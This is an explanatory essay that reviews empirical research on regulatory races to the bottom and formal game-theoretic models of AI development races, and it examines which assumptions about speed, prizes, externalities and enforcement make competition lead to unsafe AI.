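# What Research on Races to the Bottom Implies for Assumptions About AI Races

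## What a race to the bottom is and how to detect one

A race to the bottom is a process in which competitors lower their standards because rivals have lowered theirs, or might, leaving all with lower standards than they would jointly choose. The standards can be pollution laws, labor protections, tax rates, or the safety tests a company runs before selling a product. *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022) traces the basic logic to the French statesman Jacques Necker, who set it out in 1788. In the United States, the idea grew out of company law, after New Jersey and Delaware relaxed their rules on corporations. Justice Louis Brandeis complained in 1933 that the states' race was "one not of diligence but of laxity," and the legal scholar William Cary condemned a "Race for the Bottom" in 1974.

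Many forecasts of AI risk assume that AI developers, and the governments behind them, are in a race of this sort. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, showing them their peers' anonymous answers. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would lead to catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organizations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. With pragmatic safeguards, their estimate fell to between 5% and 10%. But the description they rated defined the risk as an AI "race" that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, so it already assumed that racing has this effect. The figures therefore show how seriously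 experts take the assumption and are not independent evidence for it.

The same assumption is common in the industry. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that industry insiders think the race between labs, companies and countries may be incompatible with safety. OpenAI's Charter warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that government officials, too, might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more cautiously describes the race as a possible collective-action problem, in which each actor behaves reasonably but the group ends up less safe, and adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable products can change the outcome.

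A forecaster needs to know how often competition lowers safety standards. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 2% if developers maintain their standards and 10% if competition drives them down. A forecaster who assumes competition always drives standards down will put the risk at 10%, while one who thinks this happens a quarter of the time will put it at 4%. The forecasts differ only because of this assumption about competition.

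Some evidence from other industries weighs against the race-to-the-bottom theory. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) reviewed research on labor, the environment, corporate governance and banking, and concluded that the conditions for a regulatory race hold only in rare circumstances. However, the review covers competition between jurisdictions, and AI developers also compete in other ways.

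### Three kinds of contest

The most studied contest is between governments that want to attract or keep mobile businesses. Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, describe three ways this contest could weaken environmental law. A government may relax its rules because it wants to attract foreign investment, because local firms are already leaving for cheaper places, or because firms threaten to leave, even if none has.

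Carruthers and Lamoreaux set two conditions for a race to the bottom. Firms must move in response to differences in regulation, and governments must write their rules to influence those moves. If factories stay where they are regardless of pollution law, a government gains nothing by relaxing it. If factories do move but voters care more about clean air than about keeping them, the government may let them go. AI companies can also choose between jurisdictions based on their rules. *AI regulation*, an article on competition and arbitrage, describes how these companies could share the gains from doing so with local governments, which would encourage some of them to offer light regulation.

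For firms competing for customers, the standard at risk is the firm's own practice, such as how long it tests a product. Cutting that standard can make the product cheaper or bring it to market sooner, but this is profitable only if customers don't notice the difference or don't mind it. Whether competition lowers the standard depends heavily on the harm externality, the part of the damage from an unsafe product that falls on others and not on its maker. If a company's customers bear the harm and can see it coming, competition may reward the safer firm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that the market or the fear of costly regulation may give AI labs some profit motive to be safe, but argues that fierce competition may distort their calculation.

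Rivals may also compete to be first. Patents are the standard example, because the inventor who arrives second may get nothing. The important factors in such a contest are the first-mover prize, meaning the extra reward for arriving before rivals, and the safety-speed trade-off, meaning how much time or resources spent on safety reduce the chance of being first. A firm that might lose some sales by being careful in an ordinary market could lose everything in a winner-take-all contest. Formal models of AI races derive partly from models of patent races, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges.

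All three contests occur in AI at once. A company may lobby for lighter rules in one country, compete with several other companies for subscribers, and try to build a more capable system before any of them does. Evidence that governments seldom undercut one another's pollution laws is relevant to the lobbying, but much less so to the attempt to build a more capable system first.

### Low standards, falling standards and standards that never rose

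To show a race to the bottom, a researcher has to establish that a standard fell and that competition caused the fall. A low standard alone is not enough, since a country may have weak labor protections because it is poor, its unions are weak, or its government is hostile to them. Many studies examine something else. Holzinger and Sommerer point out that some examine whether factories move to places with lax rules, which is a possible cause of a race but doesn't show that any government relaxed its rules. Others track pollution levels, which also depend on enforcement and on how much industry produces.

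Counting changes in the rules themselves is more direct. Holzinger and Sommerer counted 918 changes to 17 environmental policies in 24 countries between 1970 and 2005, of which 865 made the rules stricter. These figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse in standards, but they cannot show how strict the rules would have become without competition between countries.

Regulatory chill occurs when fear of losing to competitors keeps standards from rising, even if no existing standard is lowered. Child labor in the early 20th century is an example. According to *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996), reform slowed in the industrialized Northern states because they feared losing factories to the South, where child labor was still legal. Congress eventually set a floor, an enforced minimum standard that binds every competitor, and the Supreme Court upheld it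 in 1941.

Regulatory chill, in which fear of competition keeps a government from raising its standards, is hard to distinguish from a lack of interest in raising them. If nobody in a state wanted a child labor law, the standard would have stayed the same even without competition. The legal scholars Daniel Esty and Damien Geradin argued in 1998 that nobody can prove regulatory chill empirically, because it would require hearing "the bell that does not ring." Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi are a little more hopeful. They reason that if governments improve their standards after their competitors do, then a lack of improvement among competitors probably explains some of the cases in which governments left their standards unchanged. This inference holds only if someone at home was already pushing for higher standards and fear of competition was holding them back.

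People also disagree about what "bottom" means. Swire separates two claims that people often treat as one, the descriptive claim that competition makes rules laxer and the value judgment that the laxer rules are worse. Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a judge, agreed with Cary that competition between states had loosened company law, but thought the result was good for shareholders. Supporters of his view called this a race to the top, even though the rules had become less strict. To avoid that confusion, it is best to reserve "race to the top" for competition that leads rivals to raise their standards. On the definition above, a race to the bottom requires both of Swire's claims to be true. Standards must fall, and they must end up lower than the competitors would have chosen together.

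### The standard test

Economists and political scientists usually look for races by estimating how strongly each government reacts to its rivals. When one actor changes its standard in response to a rival's standard, in either direction, this is called strategic interaction. Agrawal, Hoyt and Wilson (2020) clearly explain the usual method, the spatial lag model, in *Local Policy Choice*. Despite the model's name, the "distance" between two governments need not be geographic.

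The researcher first records every government's standard in every year, then chooses weights that express how much each rival matters to each government. California may pay more attention to Oregon than to New York, for instance, or the reverse if it competes with New York for the same firms. A government's weight on itself is zero, and its weights on all the others usually add up to one. If a state gives a weight of 0.75 to a rival whose standard is 8 and a weight of 0.25 to a rival whose standard is 4, the weighted average is 7.

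The last step is a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity changes with others:

*own standard = slope × weighted average of rivals' standards + own characteristics + fixed differences between places + effects of the year + error*

"Own characteristics" includes factors such as income and population. The slope is the number of interest. With a slope of 0.5, a one-unit fall in the rivals' average is associated with a half-unit fall in the home standard. If only the rival with a weight of 0.75 cuts its standard by one unit, the average falls by 0.75 and the home standard is predicted to fall by 0.375.

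Reactions can set off further reactions. Suppose two states, A and B, both start with a standard of 10 and respond to each other with a slope of 0.5. A new government in A then cuts its standard by one unit for reasons of its own.

| Step | Change | A's standard | B's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cuts by 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | B responds with a cut of 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 3 | A responds with a cut of 0.25 | 8.75 | 9.5 |
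| 4 | B responds with a cut of 0.125 | 8.75 | 9.375 |
| End | Further cuts shrink toward zero | 8.67 | 9.33 |

A ends about 1.33 units below where it started, and B about 0.67. Each response is half the size of the one before, so the total cut is limited. For any slope *s* between zero and one, A's final cut is 1/(1 − *s*²) and B's is *s*/(1 − *s*²). With a slope of 0.2, A falls by 1.04 and B by 0.21, so the rivalry adds almost nothing. With a slope of 0.9, they fall by 5.26 and 4.74. The cuts stop shrinking only when the slope reaches one, and the standards then fall until they hit zero or something outside the model stops them.

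People usually picture a race to the bottom as this last case, in which any cut leads to a collapse. When the slope is positive but below one, the effect is milder, because competition magnifies the first cut and spreads it to the rival but the process then settles. Whether that matters depends on the size of the slope, the size of the first cut, and how much harm each unit of cutting does.

### Why a positive slope proves little

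Brueckner (2003), in *Strategic Interaction Among Governments*, gives the conventional reading of these results, that a nonzero slope confirms strategic interaction. A positive slope does not by itself confirm a race to the bottom, because it is just as consistent with a race to the top. If A in the example had instead raised its standard by one unit, A would have ended at 11.33 and B at 10.67.

*When Does Inter-Jurisdictional Competition Engender a “Race to the Bottom”?* (Costa-Font, De-Albuquerque and Doucouliagos, 2015) combined 341 estimates from 32 studies and found that governments react to each other's spending. But the reaction may lower spending, as when governments cut welfare to discourage poor households from moving in, or raise it, as when they improve schools to attract wealthier ones.

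Governments also copy each other without competing for anything mobile. Voters may judge their own leaders by comparing them with those next door, which economists call yardstick competition. Agrawal and colleagues describe a test by Timothy Besley and Anne Case, who found that US governors followed neighboring states' taxes when they could run for reelection but not when term limits barred them. Firms could move in either case, so the difference suggests that governors were responding to voters. *The Race to the Middle*, a law review article on American states, gives other reasons for similar laws, including corporations' preference for familiar rules and a lower risk of federal intervention. Costs and benefits that cross borders can also lead governments to adopt similar policies. Agrawal and colleagues show that competition for mobile business, yardstick competition and cross-border spillovers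 all lead to the same regression equation, so a researcher cannot tell from the slope alone which one is responsible.

Common shocks are an even simpler explanation for standards that move together. A recession can lead two states to cut their standards in the same year even if neither pays attention to the other. Including an effect for each year in the regression helps only if the recession affects every state equally.

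State taxes on capital fell markedly in recent decades, which looked to many observers like a race to the bottom. *Tax Competition Among U.S. States* (Chirinko and Wilson, 2011) tested this using data on 48 states from 1965 to 2006. The slope was positive when Chirinko and Wilson left out either delayed reactions or differences in how states respond to national shocks. When they included both, it was negative, meaning that states tended to move their taxes in the opposite direction from their rivals, which they compare to riding on a seesaw. One possible reason is that a tax increase in one state drives capital into a neighboring state, which can then afford to cut its own tax. On their account, taxes fell because the states faced the same economic changes, and restrictions on tax competition would have done little to stop the decline.

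A second warning comes from Finland, where the central government raised the minimum property tax rate. This forced some municipalities to increase their taxes and left others free to choose. Teemu Lyytikäinen tested whether the free municipalities followed their neighbors and found no significant response, but when he applied the traditional method, he found very strong effects. Agrawal and colleagues report that later studies using similar natural experiments are split, with some finding positive reactions, some negative and some none. Older estimates of positive slopes make up much of the literature, so they deserve some suspicion.

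A slope of zero does not prove that competition is harmless. A small town that competes for capital on a world market may keep its taxes low without reacting to any particular neighbor. Governments may also compete with several policies at once, as *Chasing the Smokestack* argues, so a state might answer a rival's weaker pollution law with a tax break, which a study of pollution law alone would miss. The slope also does not show whether standards are too low, whatever its sign. Agrawal and colleagues are explicit that no conclusion about welfare follows from it, so the value judgment in Swire's distinction needs separate evidence.

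### Five choices that can change the answer

Several studies of labor rights had used versions of this test and reported a race to the bottom. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi argue that this conclusion was premature because it rested on five questionable design choices. When they made those choices differently, they found no race among countries competing for export markets.

The most basic test for a race to the bottom is whether governments follow their rivals down but not up. The theory predicts that they will follow rivals down, and makes no prediction about what they do when rivals improve. Earlier studies mixed the two directions, so governments that copied each other's improvements could have produced the "race" in the results. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked only at countries whose competitors' labor practices had, on balance, become worse since the previous year. The same separation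 would matter in a study of AI companies, because a developer that copies its rivals' new safety tests is reacting to them without racing to the bottom.

Specificity concerns who counts as a rival. One earlier study compared countries' exports using ten very broad categories, which grouped wood products with steel even though a plywood exporter does not compete with a steel mill. Data for very fine categories are often missing, especially for developing countries, so Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi chose categories of intermediate breadth.

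A country's size as an exporter also matters, which is what proportionality means here. When two countries sell the same goods, the one that sells more has a greater influence on world prices. Cambodia therefore has more reason to worry about changes in China's labor practices than China has to worry about changes in Cambodia's. Weights based only on the similarity of exports would treat the two concerns as equal.

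Exposure heterogeneity means that some countries face more competition overall than others. The common practice of making each country's weights add up to one, as in the two-state example, hides this. If a country has a single competitor whose exports are only slightly similar to its own, that competitor receives a weight of one, just as it would if the two countries sold identical goods. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi instead divided all the weights by the same number, which preserves the differences between sheltered and exposed countries. However, the slope then no longer measures the response to a one-unit change in the rivals' average.

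Endogeneity is the hardest of the five to deal with. If A and B influence each other, a correlation between them does not show which one caused the other to change. Using the rivals' standards from the previous year helps somewhat, but governments may also respond to cuts they only expect. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi therefore used the rivals' level of democracy and the ideology of their governments to predict the rivals' labor practices, then tested whether the home country responded to the predicted part. This works only if politics abroad affects labor practices at home solely through the rivals' labor practices. The approach is also close to the traditional method that gave misleading results in Finland. But that method found reactions that the better test did not, so the Finnish case gives little reason to think that it would hide a real race.

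Even a study that handles all five well answers only a limited question. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked for a race among countries competing for export markets, and they note that races could still exist among countries competing for foreign investment or among individual firms in global supply chains.

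## How AI race models predict unsafe development

The statistical tests above need years of records on many competitors. Few such records exist for AI, so researchers have studied AI races mainly with formal models. In an AI race model, AI developers or states choose between speed and safety while competing to be first. Such a model can show that competition would make AI less safe under certain assumptions, but not that those assumptions are true. Working through the mathematics reveals which assumptions the result needs.

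### The Armstrong model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones build on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability, *c*, then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each unit of safety cancels out a unit of capability.

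The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care whose AI succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

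Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the less a team gains by cutting safety, relative to the range of capabilities. If μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If μ is 10, it helps only as much as moving up a tenth of that range.

Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They considered this close to the real situation, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so they look for a Nash equilibrium, a single safety level that no team would want to change if the others kept to it. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε.

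1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team on average, while a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the better chance of winning is worth ε*se*/μ.
3. The team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it does win, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. This costs the team ε/*n*.
4. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*.

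Rearranging gives *s* = μ/(*ne*). Safety cannot exceed 1, so the full result is

*s* = min(1, μ/(*ne*))

and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, the equilibrium safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Suppose both teams start at complete safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff, while the added risk of disaster subtracts only 0.005. The other team has the same incentive. As the teams become less safe, however, winning becomes worth less to them. At a safety level of 0.5, another cut of 0.01 would add only 0.005, which equals the loss from added risk, so the teams stop cutting.

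This outcome fits the definition of a race to the bottom. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Lower enmity raises safety considerably. If *e* is 0.5 instead of 1, two teams choose complete safety, and five teams choose a level of 0.4.

### More information and more teams

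Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Weak teams therefore take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, also capped at 1. The winner therefore takes more risk when its lead is small.

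Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity. In the last two rows, where enmity is low, it is safer for them to know everyone's.

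Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, but it makes one less likely in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than safety cuts. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 6, for example, the chance of disaster falls from about 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

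Nobody has measured μ or *e* for real AI developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is mainly useful for showing what the danger depends on. Teams take no precautions when μ is close to zero, but they are completely safe when it is large enough, even though they are still competing.

### Short races and long races

In the Armstrong model, developers earn nothing until someone wins. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added income during the race. The race has *W* rounds, and the developers share a modest benefit, *b*, in each one. Whoever finishes first gets a much larger prize, *B*. A safe developer pays a small cost every round. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves faster, at a speed *v* greater than 1, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

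Han and colleagues modeled a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating their best strategy. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start out safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

The length of the race matters a lot. In one of their examples, *b* is 4 and *B* is 10,000. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the ordinary income of 4, and unsafe developers take over unless setbacks are very likely. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and safe developers do better.

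In a short race, ordinary income is small enough to ignore, so only the prize matters. In units of the prize per round, *B*/*W*, two safe developers get 1/2 each. Two unsafe developers get *v*(1 − *p*)/2 each, because they finish *v* times as fast but lose everything with probability *p*. Both developers therefore do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*v*.

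However, developers may still choose to be unsafe. A safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe rival, while an unsafe developer gets *v*(1 − *p*) against a safe one. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, being safe is better on average only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*). When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. If the risk of a setback is between them, developers cut safety even though they would all do better if nobody did. Above 78%, they are safe without regulation. Han and colleagues conclude that forcing developers to be safe would do harm when the risk is below 33%.

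In that last conclusion, "harm" means a lower average payoff for the developers. If an unsafe AI mostly hurts people outside the race, its spread could be bad for society even when *p* is low. Han and colleagues also find that the dilemma can reverse in a long race, so that developers are more careful than is best for them as a group. With more than two developers, a wider range of risks creates a dilemma in both kinds of race.

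### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

Some leaders of AI companies warn that AI could be catastrophic while building it as fast as they can. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers an explanation that holds even if their warnings are sincere. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

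They also find a critical market size above which achieving AGI has a negative expected value for a firm, yet the firms race anyway. Below that size, a firm can expect to gain. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 60% chance of going well, in which case its builder gains 10, and a 40% chance of causing doom, in which case every firm loses 20. Building it then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If a rival builds it instead, the firm faces the same danger with no chance of the gain, so its expected value is −8. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would still rather build it than let a rival do so.

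The critical size also affects what governments should do about computing power and other resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend part of them on safety. In a crowded race, extra resources have the opposite effect on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with two or three developers.

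### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI product in the first period, or test it privately and release it in the second. Releasing the product reveals whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before the second period. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market when its rival enters.

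Suppose there is a 20% chance that a product is unsafe. A safe product earns a monopolist 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 4.5 in liability. Releasing it now yields an expected profit of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1 in the first period. If private tests are perfectly accurate, the firms learn nothing from an early release that the tests wouldn't show, so their joint profits are highest when both wait.

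Whether the firms wait depends on how much of the market the first mover keeps. Suppose the two products' risks are correlated, so that both are safe with a probability of 72%, and the firms care equally about both periods. If the first mover keeps 70% of the market instead of half, moving first is worth 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144. This is more than the expected loss of 0.1, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. At 60%, moving first is worth 0.072, which is too little for a firm to release early alone. But if both release early, they split the market, and each firm's expected loss is only 0.05, less than the 0.072 it would give up by waiting. Either both wait or both release early, and Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out." At 55%, moving first is worth 0.036, less than either loss, so both firms wait.

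Firms may instead wait too long when private tests are poor and the two products are very similar. A rival's release is then the best available safety test, so each firm would like the other to release first. Both may wait even though their combined profits would be higher if they released early. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance that the products are unsafe increases, firms first release too early, then wait too long, and at still higher risk are right to wait. These results assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage. If a single failure could do permanent damage, waiting for a rival to test the product on the public would be much less attractive.

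### 18 months or 69 months

These models show the direction in which competition pushes developers, but give little information about the size of the effect. The economist Li Gan tries to estimate it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He models three AI labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

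Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, roughly the accumulated risk of catastrophe, before a lab will accept it. For a lab in a race, the answer is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. Two forces make this hurdle high. One is the harm externality. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which turns *r* into *Nr*. The other is the contest for the prize, which adds the second term. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for every lab to maximize their joint payoff, both forces disappear and the hurdle is just *r*.

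With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 0.25% a month under a common rule, 0.75% with the harm externality alone, and 8.3% in a full race. The resulting speeds are very different:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest without the harm externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
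| Harm externality without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest and the harm externality multiply each other, so neither explains the race by itself, and the share of the danger due to each depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If he removes the harm externality first, the contest accounts for only 39%. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe in a full race from 75% to 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the harm externality becomes the larger cause.

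The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as are the number of labs and an estimate that government-enforced safety rules would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40%. Gan assumed the discount rate, the size of the prize and the 5% of computing power that goes to safety. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The contest therefore looks powerful partly because he fitted it to a speed he had already assumed.

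The 69 months and the 6% are outputs of the model, but they depend on those inputs. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. The benefit of delay also depends on steady progress in safety research. Without that progress, going slower would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

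### When rivals can hold each other back

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace and keeps to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm may hold back if it knows that its rival will slow down when it slows down and race if it races.

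Restraint is easier to sustain when racing is more dangerous. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the rate of disaster in a race is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. In between, the same two firms may race or cooperate, depending on what each expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

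Fudenberg and Koh's model also differs from the Armstrong model on the effect of information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In the Armstrong model, teams choose their safety level only once, so they cannot use what they know to reward or punish one another. The effect of transparency on safety depends on whether developers have time to react to what they learn.

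The models also disagree about what one careful company can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, a company that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its rivals to slow down as well. In Gan's model, if one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

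### The assumptions that carry the results

The prediction that competition makes AI unsafe rests on five main assumptions: being safer makes a developer much slower, the first to succeed gets most of the reward, the harm falls largely on others, nobody enforces a minimum safety standard, and rivals respond to one another. Not every model uses all five, but the danger generally shrinks as each one becomes less true.

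Most of these models assume that safety and speed compete directly. A team in the Armstrong model loses a point of score for each point of safety, and the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* fund both from one budget. Real safety work may conflict less with speed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety work is hard to separate from improving the product, so competition should encourage companies to prevent many kinds of accident. Evidence that careful developers finish about as early as careless ones, or that safety work earns back what companies spend on it, would count against the assumption. But that evidence would have to cover work on the most severe risks, which the same article argues companies neglect.

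The prediction of unsafe development assumes that the first-mover prize is large enough to justify the risk. In the example from Choi and colleagues, firms rushed when the first mover kept 70% of the market and waited when it kept 55%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) casts doubt on whether the winner of an AI race could dominate the losers completely. The assumption is weak if companies that arrive second or third usually earn nearly as much as the first, or if customers switch easily to a better product. But a company that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will still race.

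The third assumption is about who suffers when an AI is unsafe. *The Suicide Region* (2025) argues that an AI race will stop only if developers bear the harm of ruin themselves. They may not need to bear all of it. Choi and colleagues calculate that a monopolist has the right incentives when its liability equals the total harm divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is the benefit to consumers for each dollar of profit. If the harm is $10 billion and consumers gain as much as the firm does, the right liability is $5 billion. The assumption would be weaker if companies lost heavily from their own accidents, through lawsuits or lost customers, and took more care as a result. We could infer less from this about catastrophes, because no company can pay more than it owns.

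The Armstrong model assumes that developers can cut safety all the way to zero. Evidence that some minimum level of safety holds in practice, such as companies delaying or withdrawing products they would otherwise have sold, would count against this assumption. But even an enforced minimum may cover too little. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4%. Gan doesn't expect the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

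The last assumption is that developers respond to one another. In the Armstrong model, they can follow rivals up as well as down. Take two teams with full enmity and μ = 1, both at the equilibrium safety level of 0.5. If one drops to 0.4, the other does best at about 0.47, and if it rises to 0.6, the other does best at about 0.56. A study showing that AI companies copy each other's safety improvements would therefore be consistent with the model. Stronger evidence against it would be companies that ignore their rivals' safety levels, or that become more careful when a rival reduces safety, perhaps to attract worried customers. However, companies that seem to ignore their rivals may have cut safety in advance.

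## States competing for polluting industry

Researchers can use the long record of American environmental law to study whether competitors lower their standards when their rivals do. The states compete for many of the same factories and mines, and for decades they have done most of the enforcement of national pollution laws.

Fear of a race to the bottom helped create the federal environmental laws of the early 1970s. According to Graham (1998), in *Environmental Protection & the States*, the idea that states inevitably cut corners to attract business was a powerful argument for national action when Congress wrote them. The 1969 fire in industrial debris on Cleveland's Cuyahoga River and the offshore blowout that fouled Santa Barbara's beaches with oil that same year became symbols of the race.

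The argument is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states both prefer strict standards to lax ones, but either could win factories from the other by relaxing its rules alone. Each then does better by relaxing, whatever the other does, and they end up with the same factories and dirtier air. A federal minimum prevents this by stopping either state from relaxing its standards below a set level.

Under the resulting system, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national standards, and a state can run a program itself if its rules are at least as strict. *Policy Devolution and Cooperation Dilemmas* reports that states carry out over 90% of environmental enforcement. A state cannot legally set a weaker standard than the federal one, but it can inspect rarely and punish lightly.

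### Revesz's objection

In 1992, the legal scholar Richard Revesz argued that competition between states could be efficient, and that the race to the bottom was a poor reason for minimum federal standards. *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) restates the argument in four steps.

He begins by comparing a state that admits a factory to a seller. The state sells the right to locate there, and the cost of obeying its pollution rules is part of the price. Competition among sellers of most goods is beneficial, so he argues that anyone who thinks it is harmful among states should explain why states are different.

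The second step relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) explains that the model assumes capital moves freely between states, workers stay where they are, and pollution never crosses a border. Each state chooses a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. Looser limits attract capital, which raises wages. The state will loosen its limit until the harm to residents from one more unit of pollution would equal the gain in their wages. Because the same people receive the wages and breathe the air, the state's choice is also the best one for society.

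For example, suppose that allowing another ton of pollution would attract enough investment to raise wages by $80, but would do $100 of damage. The state rightly refuses. But if it would also collect $30 more in taxes than it spends on services for the new investment, it gains $110 and allows the ton. The country loses, because the $30 would otherwise have gone to another state. A subsidy has the opposite effect. A state that would have to pay $30 to attract a project will turn it away even if the project would raise wages by $120 and do only $100 of damage.

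Third, Revesz accepts that competition can go wrong in this way, but points out that it can make standards too strict as well as too lax. Studies differ on whether states, on average, tax or subsidize capital. He therefore sees no general case for federal minimums over federal maximums.

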